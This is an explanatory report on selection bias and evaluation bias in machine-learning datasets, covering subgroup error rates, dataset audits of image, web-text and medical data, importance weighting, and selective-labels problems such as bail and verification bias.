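# Selection bias and evaluation bias in machine-learning datasets

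## Samples, populations and subgroup error rates

Selection bias in machine learning is a systematic difference between a dataset and the people or cases a model will be used on, caused by how cases entered the dataset. Evaluation bias is a misleading test result caused by a test set or metric that does not reflect those people or cases. The two often occur together. The usual result is a model that scores well on average but fails often for a particular group, such as patients at one kind of hospital or speakers of one dialect.

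A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. Each example pairs features (a borrower's income and debts, the pixels of an X-ray) with a label (whether the borrower repaid, whether the patient had pneumonia). After this fitting, called training, the model predicts labels for new cases. Its target population is all the people or cases on which its makers or buyers intend to use it. They almost never have data on the whole population, so they work from a sample.

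### Training sets and test sets

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow an imaginary loan-approval system through its construction. The team first chooses a population, such as everyone in the state or only people who have applied for a loan before, and this choice limits who can appear in the data. Suppose the team then gathers records on 1,000 people. It trains the model on 600 of them (the training set), uses 100 to choose between versions (the validation set) and keeps 300 for the final evaluation (the test set). The team keeps some records out of training because a flexible model can fit accidents of its training examples, which makes its score on those examples too high.

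Developers usually pick the test cases at random from the same collected data as the training cases. This makes the two sets resemble each other, but not necessarily the target population. Suppose that one person in ten in the target population has a certain accent, but only one recording in a hundred does. After a random split, such recordings make up about 1% of each set, so the model learns little about the accent and the test barely measures how well the model handles it. If the collected data contains no such recordings, neither set will contain any.

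Medical statisticians have criticized random splitting for years. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) argue that "independent" is a misnomer for the two halves, since both come from the same source. They also object that splitting wastes data when data are scarce and tempts researchers to split again until the result looks good.

A harder test holds out a whole hospital or region. *Comparing conventional and Bayesian workflows for clinical outcome prediction modelling*, a study of severe COVID-19, split its data by hospital because practices differ between hospitals and a random split might inflate performance. The models' risk estimates fitted the training data reasonably well but the held-out hospitals poorly. Collins and colleagues recommend leaving out each place in turn when the data come from many places. They cite a model of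 deterioration in COVID-19 patients, built on data from 74,944 people in nine UK regions. Its c statistic (the chance that the model ranks a patient who deteriorated above one who did not) was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. This is good evidence of how the model performs in the UK, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a country with different hospitals, because the held-out regions came from the same dataset.

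### Overall accuracy and group accuracy

A test set of 1,000 cases might have 950 from group A and 50 from group B. If a model errs on 2% of group A (19 errors) and 30% of group B (15 errors), it makes 34 errors in all, so its overall accuracy is 96.6%.

That figure is arithmetically correct, but it is an average in which group A has nineteen times the weight of group B. If the model got every case in group B wrong, overall accuracy would still be 93.1%. The weighting also affects which model a developer picks. On a test set like this, cutting group A's error rate from 2% to 1% prevents between nine and ten errors, and cutting group B's from 30% to 10% prevents ten. A developer who compares models by overall accuracy would be close to indifferent between the two improvements.

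The average is also only right for this mix of groups. If group B makes up 20% of the target population, the same model with the same error rates is 92.4% accurate there, and with equal numbers of each group it is 84% accurate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the general case as a mixture: each group $g$ has an error rate $e_g$ and a share $\beta_g$ of the cases that the model will meet, and nobody knows those shares in advance. Since an average cannot exceed its largest member,

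$$\max_{\beta}\sum_g \beta_g e_g = \max_g e_g .$$

The highest possible error rate for any mix of groups is that of the worst group. Here that group is B, with 70% accuracy, so overall accuracy cannot fall below 70% however the mix of A and B changes. This guarantee covers only the listed groups and assumes that the error rate within each group does not change.

A subgroup is any part of the population defined by one or more attributes, such as age, skin tone or hospital. An intersectional subgroup, such as Black women under 30, is defined by several. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results separately for each subgroup. In the example, this means reporting two numbers, 98% and 70%, instead of one.

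### A table of outcomes

Accuracy gives all errors the same weight, although missing a cancer and wrongly flagging a healthy patient are different mistakes. The invented table below sorts 1,000 patients by whether they have a disease and whether a model flags them.

| | Model flags | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
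| Does not have it | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of real positives that the model finds (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it wrongly flags (90 of 900, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged patients who really have the disease (80 of 170, or about 47%). Accuracy is 89%, below the 90% that a model would reach if it never flagged anyone.

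*Bayesian Sampling Bias Correction* (2020) points out that precision depends on how common the disease is. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, is used in a clinic where 10 patients in 1,000 have the disease, it finds 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 healthy people, so precision drops to about 7%. A test set with too high a proportion of sick patients will therefore overstate the model's precision in use, even if the model handles every kind of patient as well as before.

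Most models produce a score, which a rule then turns into a yes or a no. The simplest rule in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) counts every score above a fixed decision threshold as a yes. Lowering the threshold increases both true positives and false positives.

Calibration concerns the scores themselves, when they are meant as probabilities. Collins and colleagues define it as agreement between estimated risks and observed outcomes. The disease is present in 47% of the 170 flagged patients and about 2.4% of the other 830. The model is calibrated at this coarse level if its estimated risks for the two groups average 47% and 2.4%. If its estimates for the flagged patients averaged 80%, it would badly overestimate their risk, although every count in the table would be the same.

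Each of these measures can differ between groups behind a single table. Suppose 90 of the 100 sick patients are men, of whom the model finds 76, and 10 are women, of whom it finds 4. Sensitivity is then 84% for men and 40% for women, and the table still reads 80 of 100. (Which measures ought to match across groups is what rival fairness criteria disagree about.)

### Group imbalance, class imbalance and edge cases

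Group imbalance means unequal numbers of examples from different subgroups, like the 950 and 50 above. Class imbalance means unequal numbers of examples with different labels, like the 100 sick and 900 healthy patients. A dataset can have one without the other. Yang and colleagues, who sorted twelve datasets by type, list MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays, as imbalanced across groups but not labels. They list MIMICNotes, where the task is to predict from clinical notes whether a patient will die, as imbalanced across labels but not groups.

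A dataset can have enough examples of each group and each label but very few of a particular combination. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs that researchers often use to train models to recognise hair colour. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives its make-up as 44% non-blond women, 41% non-blond men, 14% blond women and 1% blond men. Men make up 42% of the dataset and blond people 15%, which is plenty to learn from in a dataset this large, but Yang and colleagues count only 1,387 pictures of blond men among the 162,770 used for training. Because about 93% of the blond people are women, a model can improve its overall accuracy by treating signs of sex as evidence of hair colour, but this shortcut fails on blond men.

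Edge cases are inputs or combinations of conditions that ordinary samples seldom contain. Datasets often have no column that marks them, so someone has to search for them. *WOD-E2E* (2025) presents a set of difficult scenes found through such a search by the driverless-car company Waymo. Automated mining kept 6,888 miles of driving, 0.1% of the total, and human reviewers accepted 30% of what the mining found, which left 0.03%.

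Whether a condition counts as rare depends on what it is compared with. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a dataset of a thousand nine-second driving scenes. Its creators looked for accidents, road closures and bad weather, and they also counted as rare anything outside the most common 80% of an older dataset, nuScenes. Night driving qualified because 88% of the nuScenes scenes took place by day. But night driving is common, so it is closer to an under-sampled condition than an edge case. More recording after dark would supply it, whereas ordinary recording might go on for years without capturing a particular kind of crash.

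### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag object to the phrase "biased data" because it covers problems with different causes and solutions. They imagine a researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague whose hiring model marks women down also adds more women to his data, but his model doesn't improve because its labels are human ratings of candidates, and new ratings from the same people reflect the same prejudice. To separate such cases, Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm by where they arise in a system's life cycle.

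| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data reflect a state of the world that causes harm when a model reproduces it | Text-trained models link "nurse" with women |
| Representation bias | The sample holds too little of some part of the population | About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a standard photo collection, come from the United States and 1% from China |
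| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for the real quantity, or a worse one for some groups | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | A general language tool misreads slang and song lyrics in tweets by young people in Chicago |
| Learning bias | A choice made in training widens gaps in performance | Shrinking a model costs it most on rare kinds of example |
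| Evaluation bias | The benchmark does not represent the people who will meet the model, or the metric conceals failures | Face benchmarks contain few dark-skinned women |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its purpose | Courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of sentences |

Other researchers have adopted the scheme, for instance in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022). The categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge, and one system can have several of these biases.

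Suresh and Guttag describe more than one cause of representation bias. The collectors may have had the wrong population in mind, as when a model built on data from Boston is used in Indianapolis. The sampling may also be uneven, as when records of an infectious disease exist only for patients ill enough to be sent for screening. Suresh and Guttag call the population the collectors had in mind the "target population" and the people on whom the finished system is used the "use population", but here "target population" always means the people on whom the model is to be used.

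Their remaining case involves no sampling error. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, a perfect random sample of those adults will contain 5% pregnant people, and the model will have less data about them to learn from. An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), states formally that representation bias can occur even when the training distribution equals the true one, so that there is no selection bias in the statistical sense. How much this matters presumably depends on the group's size in the dataset as well as its share, since 5% of a thousand records is 50 people and 5% of a million is 50,000.

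Evaluation bias enters later than representation bias and can exist without it. If a model is trained on little data from group B but tested on plenty, its failures on that group will be visible, and its makers can address them. A model trained on good data but tested on a narrow benchmark may be sound, but its score is not evidence of that. Randomly splitting a single flawed dataset produces the damaging combination, in which both the training and test sets have too little data from a group.

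Neither fault explains the bias found in the best-known study of a badly chosen label. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. As a result, at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. More records of Black patients would only have improved the algorithm's predictions of their costs. Changing the label did help. In the researchers' experiments, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

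### Two meanings of "selection bias"

Epidemiologists mostly study causes, so they treat selection bias as an error in an estimated effect. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, divide it into two types. Collider bias, their type I, occurs when being in the sample depends on both the cause and the outcome under study, or on things related to them. In the classic example, two diseases are unrelated in the general population, but either can put a person in hospital. A hospital patient who doesn't have one of the diseases must have been admitted for some other reason, and so is more likely than average to have the other disease. Among patients, each disease therefore seems to protect against the other.

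Generalizability bias, their type II, appears when the sample over-represents people for whom the effect is unusually large or small. Their example is a study of breastfeeding and asthma in Melbourne that included only families whose parents could read and understand English. If breastfeeding affects asthma differently in other families, the estimate is wrong for the city as a whole.

In machine learning the concern is usually prediction, and the definition is about who gets in. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) gives each case a variable $s$, equal to 1 if the case enters the data and 0 if not. Sample selection bias holds when the probability of selection for a case with features $x$ differs between training and testing:

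$$P_{tr}(s \mid x) \neq P_{te}(s \mid x).$$

This condition does not involve cause or effect. Researchers who test language models also use "selection bias" in a sense unrelated to sampling, to mean that a model favours certain answer positions in multiple-choice questions. For example, *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models tended to avoid option D.

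From here on, this report uses "selection bias" to mean a systematic difference between a dataset and the target population that comes from how cases got into the dataset, whether or not anyone is estimating a causal effect. It refers to collider bias by that name, not as selection bias.

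## How people and cases are left out of datasets

Most makers of machine-learning datasets collected images, records or text that were easy to get, rather than planning a sample of a target population. Researchers have measured the loss of cases through the choice of source, the wording of searches, people's refusal to take part, and data cleaning.

### Photographs from the web

A convenience sample consists of whatever cases are easiest to reach. ImageNet and Open Images, both free image collections, are convenience samples when developers who lack their own data train on them. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) examined which countries the photographs came from. They could identify the country for about 2 million of the 9 million photographs in Open Images. Of these, 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe, including 32%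 from the United States, while 2% came from India and 1% from China. The United States' share of ImageNet was even larger. The 2 million photographs may differ from the rest of Open Images, but they would have to differ greatly for India's true share to be close to its share of the world's population.

To see whether this mattered, Shankar and colleagues asked crowd workers in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. Models trained on either collection were much less likely to recognise these bridegrooms than those in the standard test sets. The ImageNet model often labelled them "chain mail", a kind of armour. The workers used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, so the test may have left out the pictures that classifiers handle worst.

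In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) avoided that problem by using Dollar Street, a set of photographs taken in 264 homes across 54 countries. They tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial, and counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five guesses matched the object. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those living on more than $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems labelled a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home as food.

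DeVries and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how people build image datasets. Collectors usually start from a list of English words and download photographs tagged with them, so they miss a wedding photograph tagged in Hindi. When the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for the same things in English and in Hindi, the results looked clearly different. Neither team retrained a system on better-balanced photographs, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the training data. Some of it may come from the test labels. In Dollar Street, "refrigerator" can mean a pot that a poor household uses to keep things cool, and a system might not recognize the pot no matter how many photographs of Somali kitchens it had been trained on.

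### Hospitals, regions and volunteers

Medical researchers tend to use records from hospitals they work with. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, reviewed 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that trained diagnostic algorithms on data from American patients. They could identify the location of at least one group of patients in 56 of the studies. California appeared in 22 of these, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14, while 34 states appeared in none. About a fifth of Americans live in California, Massachusetts and New York. According to Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020), 71% of the 56 studies used data from at least one of those three states, and 60% used data only from those states.

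The review counted studies, not patients, and it did not test whether the algorithms worked worse elsewhere. Whether they do presumably depends on the diagnosis. A fractured wrist should look much the same on an X-ray in Kansas as in Boston, but a lung disease linked to local dust or industry might not.

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, a more recent and worldwide audit, covers 171 studies with 209,772 patients. Of the 164 studies that reported a location, 47 drew their patients from China and 31 from the United States. High-income countries supplied 62.2% of the patient groups, upper-middle-income countries 32.9%, lower-middle-income countries 4.9% and low-income countries none. China ranks first here but supplied only about 1% of the photographs in ImageNet and Open Images, so a country's share of one kind of data is a poor guide to its share of another.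 Most of the Chinese and American samples came from affluent regions or cities, a gap that national totals hide.

Often nobody can check which groups are missing from a dataset, because the study doesn't report its makeup. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 studies of clinical models, found that 84% gave no ethnic breakdown of their patients. Among the American studies, 44% gave none.

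Even a carefully planned sample misses the people who decline to join it. UK Biobank, a health study, invited some 9.2 million people and recruited about 5.5% of them, or about half a million. These volunteers were healthier on average than the general population. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, cite evidence that such selection has distorted studies of the links between genes and traits. Hospital records usually have the opposite bias, because sicker people use hospitals more. Merging the two sources may not cancel the biases, since the people missing from one may also be missing from the other.

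### Filters on web text and images

Developers of language models start from large crawls of the web and then remove most of the text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined one filtered crawl, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which developers have used to train several large models. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of its pages. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, C4 had about 340 hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably understate those countries' contribution, because many of their sites run on servers abroad.

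C4's creators then deleted every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model trained on tweets and census data, and compared the corpus before and after the deletions.

| Most likely dialect of the document | Share that the word list removed |
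|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

The list was imprecise even for its own purpose. When Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of the deleted documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters, and other clusters dealt with medicine, law or politics. They also read 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

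Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, extended the audit to twelve open corpora. Documents in African American English made up 0.007% to 0.18% of each corpus, except for a baseline corpus of educational pages, where they made up 0.0009%. The researchers also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English.

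These counts are noisy. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to judge 1,054 of the C4 texts that the same dialect model had picked out. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The 42% in the table is therefore the removal rate for documents that the model labelled as African American English, and the rate for genuine writing in the dialect could be higher or lower.

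The word list also explains less of the shortage than its removal rate suggests. Deas and colleagues calculated that such documents made up 0.11% of C4 before the list was applied and 0.07% after, so most of the shortage was already there. They suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, since transcripts of everyday speech are rare online. A higher count would not necessarily mean more writing by native speakers. The speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of the dialect were probably not written by native speakers. Some of those texts were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect.

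A common filter for captioned images is CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image and a text match. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied it to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from the web and kept the best-matching 30%, as the creators of several training sets had done. Pairs with English captions made up 35.5% of the total and passed 48% of the time, so they made up about 57% of what remained. Their higher pass rate is expected, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. Pages from non-Western countries also tended to pass less often than pages from Western ones.

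The filter also widened the gap between men and women. In pictures with a single face, those that Amazon's face-analysis software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% after. Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, meaning that groups that are already scarce lose more of their data. Their own results don't always fit the pattern, since White faces made up about two-thirds of the sample but passed the filter less often than Black or Latino faces. The differences may partly reflect how carefully captions are written on different websites, which would affect any filter that checks captions against pictures.

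Other audits find that quality filters favour some subjects and social positions over others. *AboutMe* (2024) tested ten filters on websites whose owners describe themselves, and found that removal rates varied with the owner's role and occupation, apparently because the filters favour certain topics. Hong and colleagues also describe an audit of the filter used for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. That filter was more likely to rate writing as high-quality if it came from larger, wealthier or urban schools.

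### What selection does to the data

How much harm a gap does depends on the reason for it. Let $x$ be a case's features and $y$ its label, and let $S=1$ if the case entered the dataset. Bayes' rule then relates the data to the target population:

$$P(x,y\mid S=1)=\frac{P(S=1\mid x,y)}{P(S=1)}\,P(x,y).$$

The fraction shows how much the dataset over- or under-represents each kind of case. If it equals 1 everywhere, there is no selection bias.

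In the mildest case, selection depends only on $x$. For example, a clinic might keep records mainly of older patients, with age among the features. Once $x$ is fixed, being in the data gives no further information about $y$, so $P(y\mid x,S=1)=P(y\mid x)$. The relationship the model has to learn is unchanged, but the data contain few examples of some parts of it. In 2004 the computer scientist Bianca Zadrozny distinguished learning methods that this kind of selection does not harm, given enough data, from methods whose result also depends on how common each $x$ is. Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship is an example of the second kind, because the line fits best where the data are densest. Average test error is wrong for both kinds of method, because the test set has the wrong mix of cases.

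Selection by group membership is equally mild if the features include the group, or if the group makes no difference to $y$ once $x$ is known. Otherwise the dataset mixes groups with different relationships between $x$ and $y$ in the wrong proportions. Suppose a test result means a 10% risk of disease for city patients and a 40% risk for rural patients. In a population that is half city and half rural, with the result equally common in both groups, a person with that result has a 25% risk. In a sample that is 90% city, the risk is 13%. A model trained on that sample without the patient's address will learn 13%, and collecting more data in the same proportions will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

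Selection on the outcome directly changes the relationship between the features and the outcome. If sick people are five times as likely to enter the data as healthy people with the same features $x$, a true risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) appears as odds of 5 to 9, or about 36%. Dividing the odds by five corrects this, but the factor is usually unknown and may vary with $x$.

In 1979, the economist James Heckman addressed this kind of problem in wage data, which cover only people in work. People often stay out of work because the wages they are offered are low. Heckman's method first estimates each person's probability of working, then adds a correction term to the wage equation. It depends on assumptions about how the unobserved influences on working and on wages vary together. Lenders have a similar problem because they observe repayment only for the applicants they accepted. Liu and colleagues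 point out that Heckman's correction was designed to estimate effects and does not directly apply to evaluating a prediction model.

### Importance weighting

When selection depends only on $x$, reweighting the sample can recover the average error in the target population. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x,y)=\frac{P(S=1)}{P(S=1\mid x)}\,P(x,y\mid S=1).$$

The fraction is the importance weight $w(x)$. If $\ell(f(x),y)$ is the loss of model $f$ on a case, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, multiplying both sides by it and adding up over all cases gives

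$$E[\ell(f(x),y)]=E[\,w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\mid S=1\,].$$

The left side is the average loss in the target population, and a developer who knows the weights can estimate the right side from the sample alone. Cases that were unlikely to enter the data get larger weights.

Take a sample of 900 city cases and 100 rural ones from a population of 10,000 that is half city and half rural. The chance of selection was 18% for a city case, 2% for a rural case and 10% overall. A city case therefore gets a weight of 10/18, or about 0.56, and a rural case gets 10/2, or 5. If the model errs on 5% of the city cases (45 errors) and 20% of the rural ones (20 errors), the unweighted error rate is 65 in 1,000, or 6.5%. The weighted rate is

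$$\frac{45\times 0.556+20\times 5}{1000}=\frac{25+100}{1000}=12.5\%,$$

which is the plain average of 5% and 20%, as it should be for a half-and-half population.

The correction costs precision. A standard measure of the cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry about as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{900\times 0.556^2+100\times 5^2}\approx 360.$$

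In this example even 360 is optimistic, because the model's errors are least predictable on the heavily weighted rural cases. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty from random sampling, is about 2 percentage points for the weighted estimate and 0.8 for the unweighted one. Weighting also adds no information about rural cases, so the 20% rural error rate is still based on 20 errors among 100 cases.

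If the sample had contained no rural cases, $P(S=1\mid x)$ would have been zero for them and their weight would have been undefined. The calculation would still run on the 900 city cases and return 5%, with no sign that half of the population was missing. Patients in the 34 states absent from the studies that Kaushal and colleagues reviewed are missing in the same way. A developer can assume that they resemble patients in California, but weighting provides no evidence that they do.

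Weighting also requires knowledge of how selection worked. Because a dataset contains only the selected cases ($S=1$), developers have to estimate the chance of selection using outside data, such as a census, and can do so only for characteristics that both sources record. If selection depended on income but the developer weights only by urban or rural residence, the weighted data can still include too few poor people. For a web corpus, there is no census of everything that people might have written.

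Weighting by group fails when selection depends on the outcome, even if the group totals are right. Suppose rural patients reached the hospital only when they were severely ill, and the model has a higher error rate on the mildly ill patients who stayed at home. Counting each severe rural case five times does not add any mild ones, so the estimated error rate of 12.5% is too low. Weights based on both place and severity would work if some patients of every kind had reached the hospital and the developer knew each kind's chance of getting there.

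### A bound for partly known selection

Liu and colleagues ask what a developer can still conclude with only part of this knowledge. They split the causes of selection into two sets. The first, $a$, contains variables such as age or income whose distribution in the target population is available, for example from a census. The second, $b$, contains causes that the dataset records but for which the developer has only population averages and variances. The method then limits the model's average loss in the target population:

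$$E[\ell(f(x),y)]\le E\!\left[w(a)\,\frac{\max_b P(x,y\mid a,b,S=1)}{P(x,y\mid a,S=1)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\;\middle|\;S=1\right].$$

The first factor is the ordinary importance weight, $P(S=1)/P(S=1\mid a)$. The second is a penalty for not knowing $b$. Among people with the same $a$, the population frequency of each kind of case is an average of its frequencies at the different values of $b$, so it is at most the highest of those frequencies. The bound therefore treats each kind of case as if everyone had the value of $b$ that makes it most common.

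The developer must also find out which variables belong in $b$. Liu and colleagues fit a model of selection that makes the weighted dataset match the known population averages and variances. They keep the variables whose estimated influence on selection is clearly different from zero. The bound holds if $a$ and $b$ together account for selection and if every kind of case in the population had some chance of entering the data.

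The main test used 255,612 participants in All of Us, a large American health research programme, as the target population. The researchers simulated biased samples from this population, with selection depending on characteristics such as income and insurance, and predicted health outcomes such as diabetes. Because they had the full data, they could compare each bound with the true loss. They deliberately chose 30 prediction tasks on which selection did noticeable harm. The bound was at or above the true loss in 97% of the tests, compared with 82% for estimates from the best of the ordinary weighting methods. On fully artificial data, the figures were 90% and 50%.

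This comparison inherently favours the bound. Ordinary weighting estimates the true loss itself, so even a good estimate will often fall slightly below it, whereas a bound is meant to fall above it. In the All of Us tests, the ordinary estimates were closer to the true loss on average. They were about 0.01 too low in log loss (a measure that penalises confident wrong predictions most), while the bound was 0.06 too high. For a hospital deciding whether a model is safe to use, overestimating the loss may well be better than underestimating it.

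The weights used to calculate the bound are also unstable. Their design effect, the factor by which weighting shrinks the effective sample, averaged 26 in the All of Us tests, so 1,000 weighted cases were about as informative as 38 unweighted ones. In the city and rural example, the design effect is 2.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that cautious users look for a value well below 10, which their own tests did not achieve. They also found that the bound can fall below the true loss when samples are small or selection is severe.

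A second test used real selection. Liu and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records on more than 200,000 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and took All of Us as the target population. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, they could measure the true increase in loss. The bound came close to it and did much better than the ordinary methods. For deaths in hospital, they had no true figure for comparison. The bound indicated some loss of performance, which fits earlier findings that mortality models from single hospitals perform poorly elsewhere. Two checkable tasks provide little evidence, and All of Us is made up of volunteers, so the test shows how well the method predicts performance on another selected group, though a more diverse one.

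The bound also applies only to average loss over the whole target population. Liu and colleagues leave bounds for individual subgroups to future work.

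## When outcomes are recorded only for some people

A dataset can contain everyone in the target population and still lack the outcome for many of them. A bank keeps the applications of people it refused, but it finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) calls such data selectively labelled, because which outcomes are recorded depends on decisions people have already made.

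The same problem arises with bail. A judge releases some defendants before trial and detains others, and only the released ones can miss their court date. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that past bail decisions therefore hide the outcomes that risk scores are designed to predict. In medicine, whether an outcome is recorded usually depends on whether a doctor ordered a definitive test. For example, a hospital may not know whether a patient's arteries are blocked unless a doctor sent the patient to have them examined.

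Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge sees each one in court, releases the 80 who seem reliable and detains the other 20. Eight of the released defendants (10%) miss their court date, and 10 of the detained defendants would have missed theirs if released. The true risk for people with this record is 18%, but a model trained on the released defendants estimates it at 10%. Testing the model on released defendants won't reveal the error, however many are in the test set, because their rate is also 10%.

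The error comes from information the judge noticed but the records omit. If the judge had used only recorded features, released and detained defendants with the same recorded features would carry the same risk, and the importance weighting described earlier could correct the average test score. Doctors also act on unrecorded information, such as how much pain patients are in and how sick they look (*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, 2023).

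### Verification bias

Medical researchers studied this problem long before machine-learning researchers did. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) cites a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes on verification bias. This bias arises when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for selected patients, and researchers use those patients to measure how accurate a cheaper test is.

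The model in the first section's table of outcomes flags 80 of 100 sick patients and 90 of 900 healthy ones. Suppose that only a biopsy can settle the diagnosis, and that doctors respond to the same signs as the model, so they biopsy 90% of the patients it flags and 10% of the rest.

| | Model flags | Model does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 80, of whom 72 have a biopsy | 20, of whom 2 have a biopsy |
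| Healthy patients | 90, of whom 81 have a biopsy | 810, of whom 81 have a biopsy |

Among biopsied patients, the model detects 72 of the 74 who are sick, so its sensitivity appears to be 97% instead of 80%. Its false positive rate appears to be 50% (81 of 162) instead of 10%.

Simple arithmetic can correct both figures if the biopsied patients in each column are typical of that column. Biopsies found disease in 47% of the flagged patients tested and 2.4% of the unflagged patients tested. Applying these rates to all 170 flagged and 830 unflagged patients gives the original 80 and 20 sick people.

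But suppose doctors had chosen 83 unflagged patients who looked unwell, and their biopsies had found 10 of the 20 missed cases. The correction would then give an estimate of 100 missed cases instead of 20, and a sensitivity of 44%. The uncorrected sensitivity would be 88%, which is closer to the true value.

### Patients who count as healthy because nobody tested them

Some datasets worsen the problem by treating every untested patient as healthy. Schubert and colleagues credit Trenton Chang, Michael Sjoding and Jenna Wiens with showing in 2022 that this can bias training labels when testing is unequal. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* notes that underserved groups are less likely to get medical tests, partly because they have worse access to care.

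Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 sick people, and doctors test 80 of the sick patients in group A but only 40 in group B. If untested patients count as healthy, the recorded rates are 8% and 4%. A model that fits these labels perfectly will predict half as much risk for group B as for group A. Even evaluating the model separately on each group will miss the error if the test set uses the same labels. A model that flagged exactly the recorded cases would appear to have 100% sensitivity in both groups, but its true sensitivity would be 80% in group A and 40% in group B.

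Developers can instead mark untested patients as unknown. This removes the false "healthy" labels, but tested patients may still differ from untested ones.

### Comparing decision-makers who differ in leniency

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction to compare a model with human decision-makers without guessing the missing outcomes. It relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others.

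Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants. A stricter judge releases 700 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 60 of those 700 miss their court date. A researcher has the model rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, then removes the 200 it ranks riskiest. Outcomes are available for all 700 who remain. If 45 of them miss their court date, the model does better than the stricter judge while releasing the same share of people.

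This works even if the judges relied on information that the records lack, but it needs several other assumptions:

- The judges must receive similar cases, which courts can ensure by assigning cases more or less at random.
- A defendant's behaviour must not depend on which judge granted release. If the lenient judge also ordered closer supervision, the comparison would credit the model with the effect of supervision.
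- The calculation treats the lenient judge's 100 detained defendants as people the model would detain too. If it would release some of them, their outcomes are still missing.

The method also cannot evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge, because there are no outcomes for people whom no judge releases. For example, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, note that defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release. Even so, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) summarises the bail research as showing that algorithms can outperform some judges in reducing reoffending.

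### Residual unfairness

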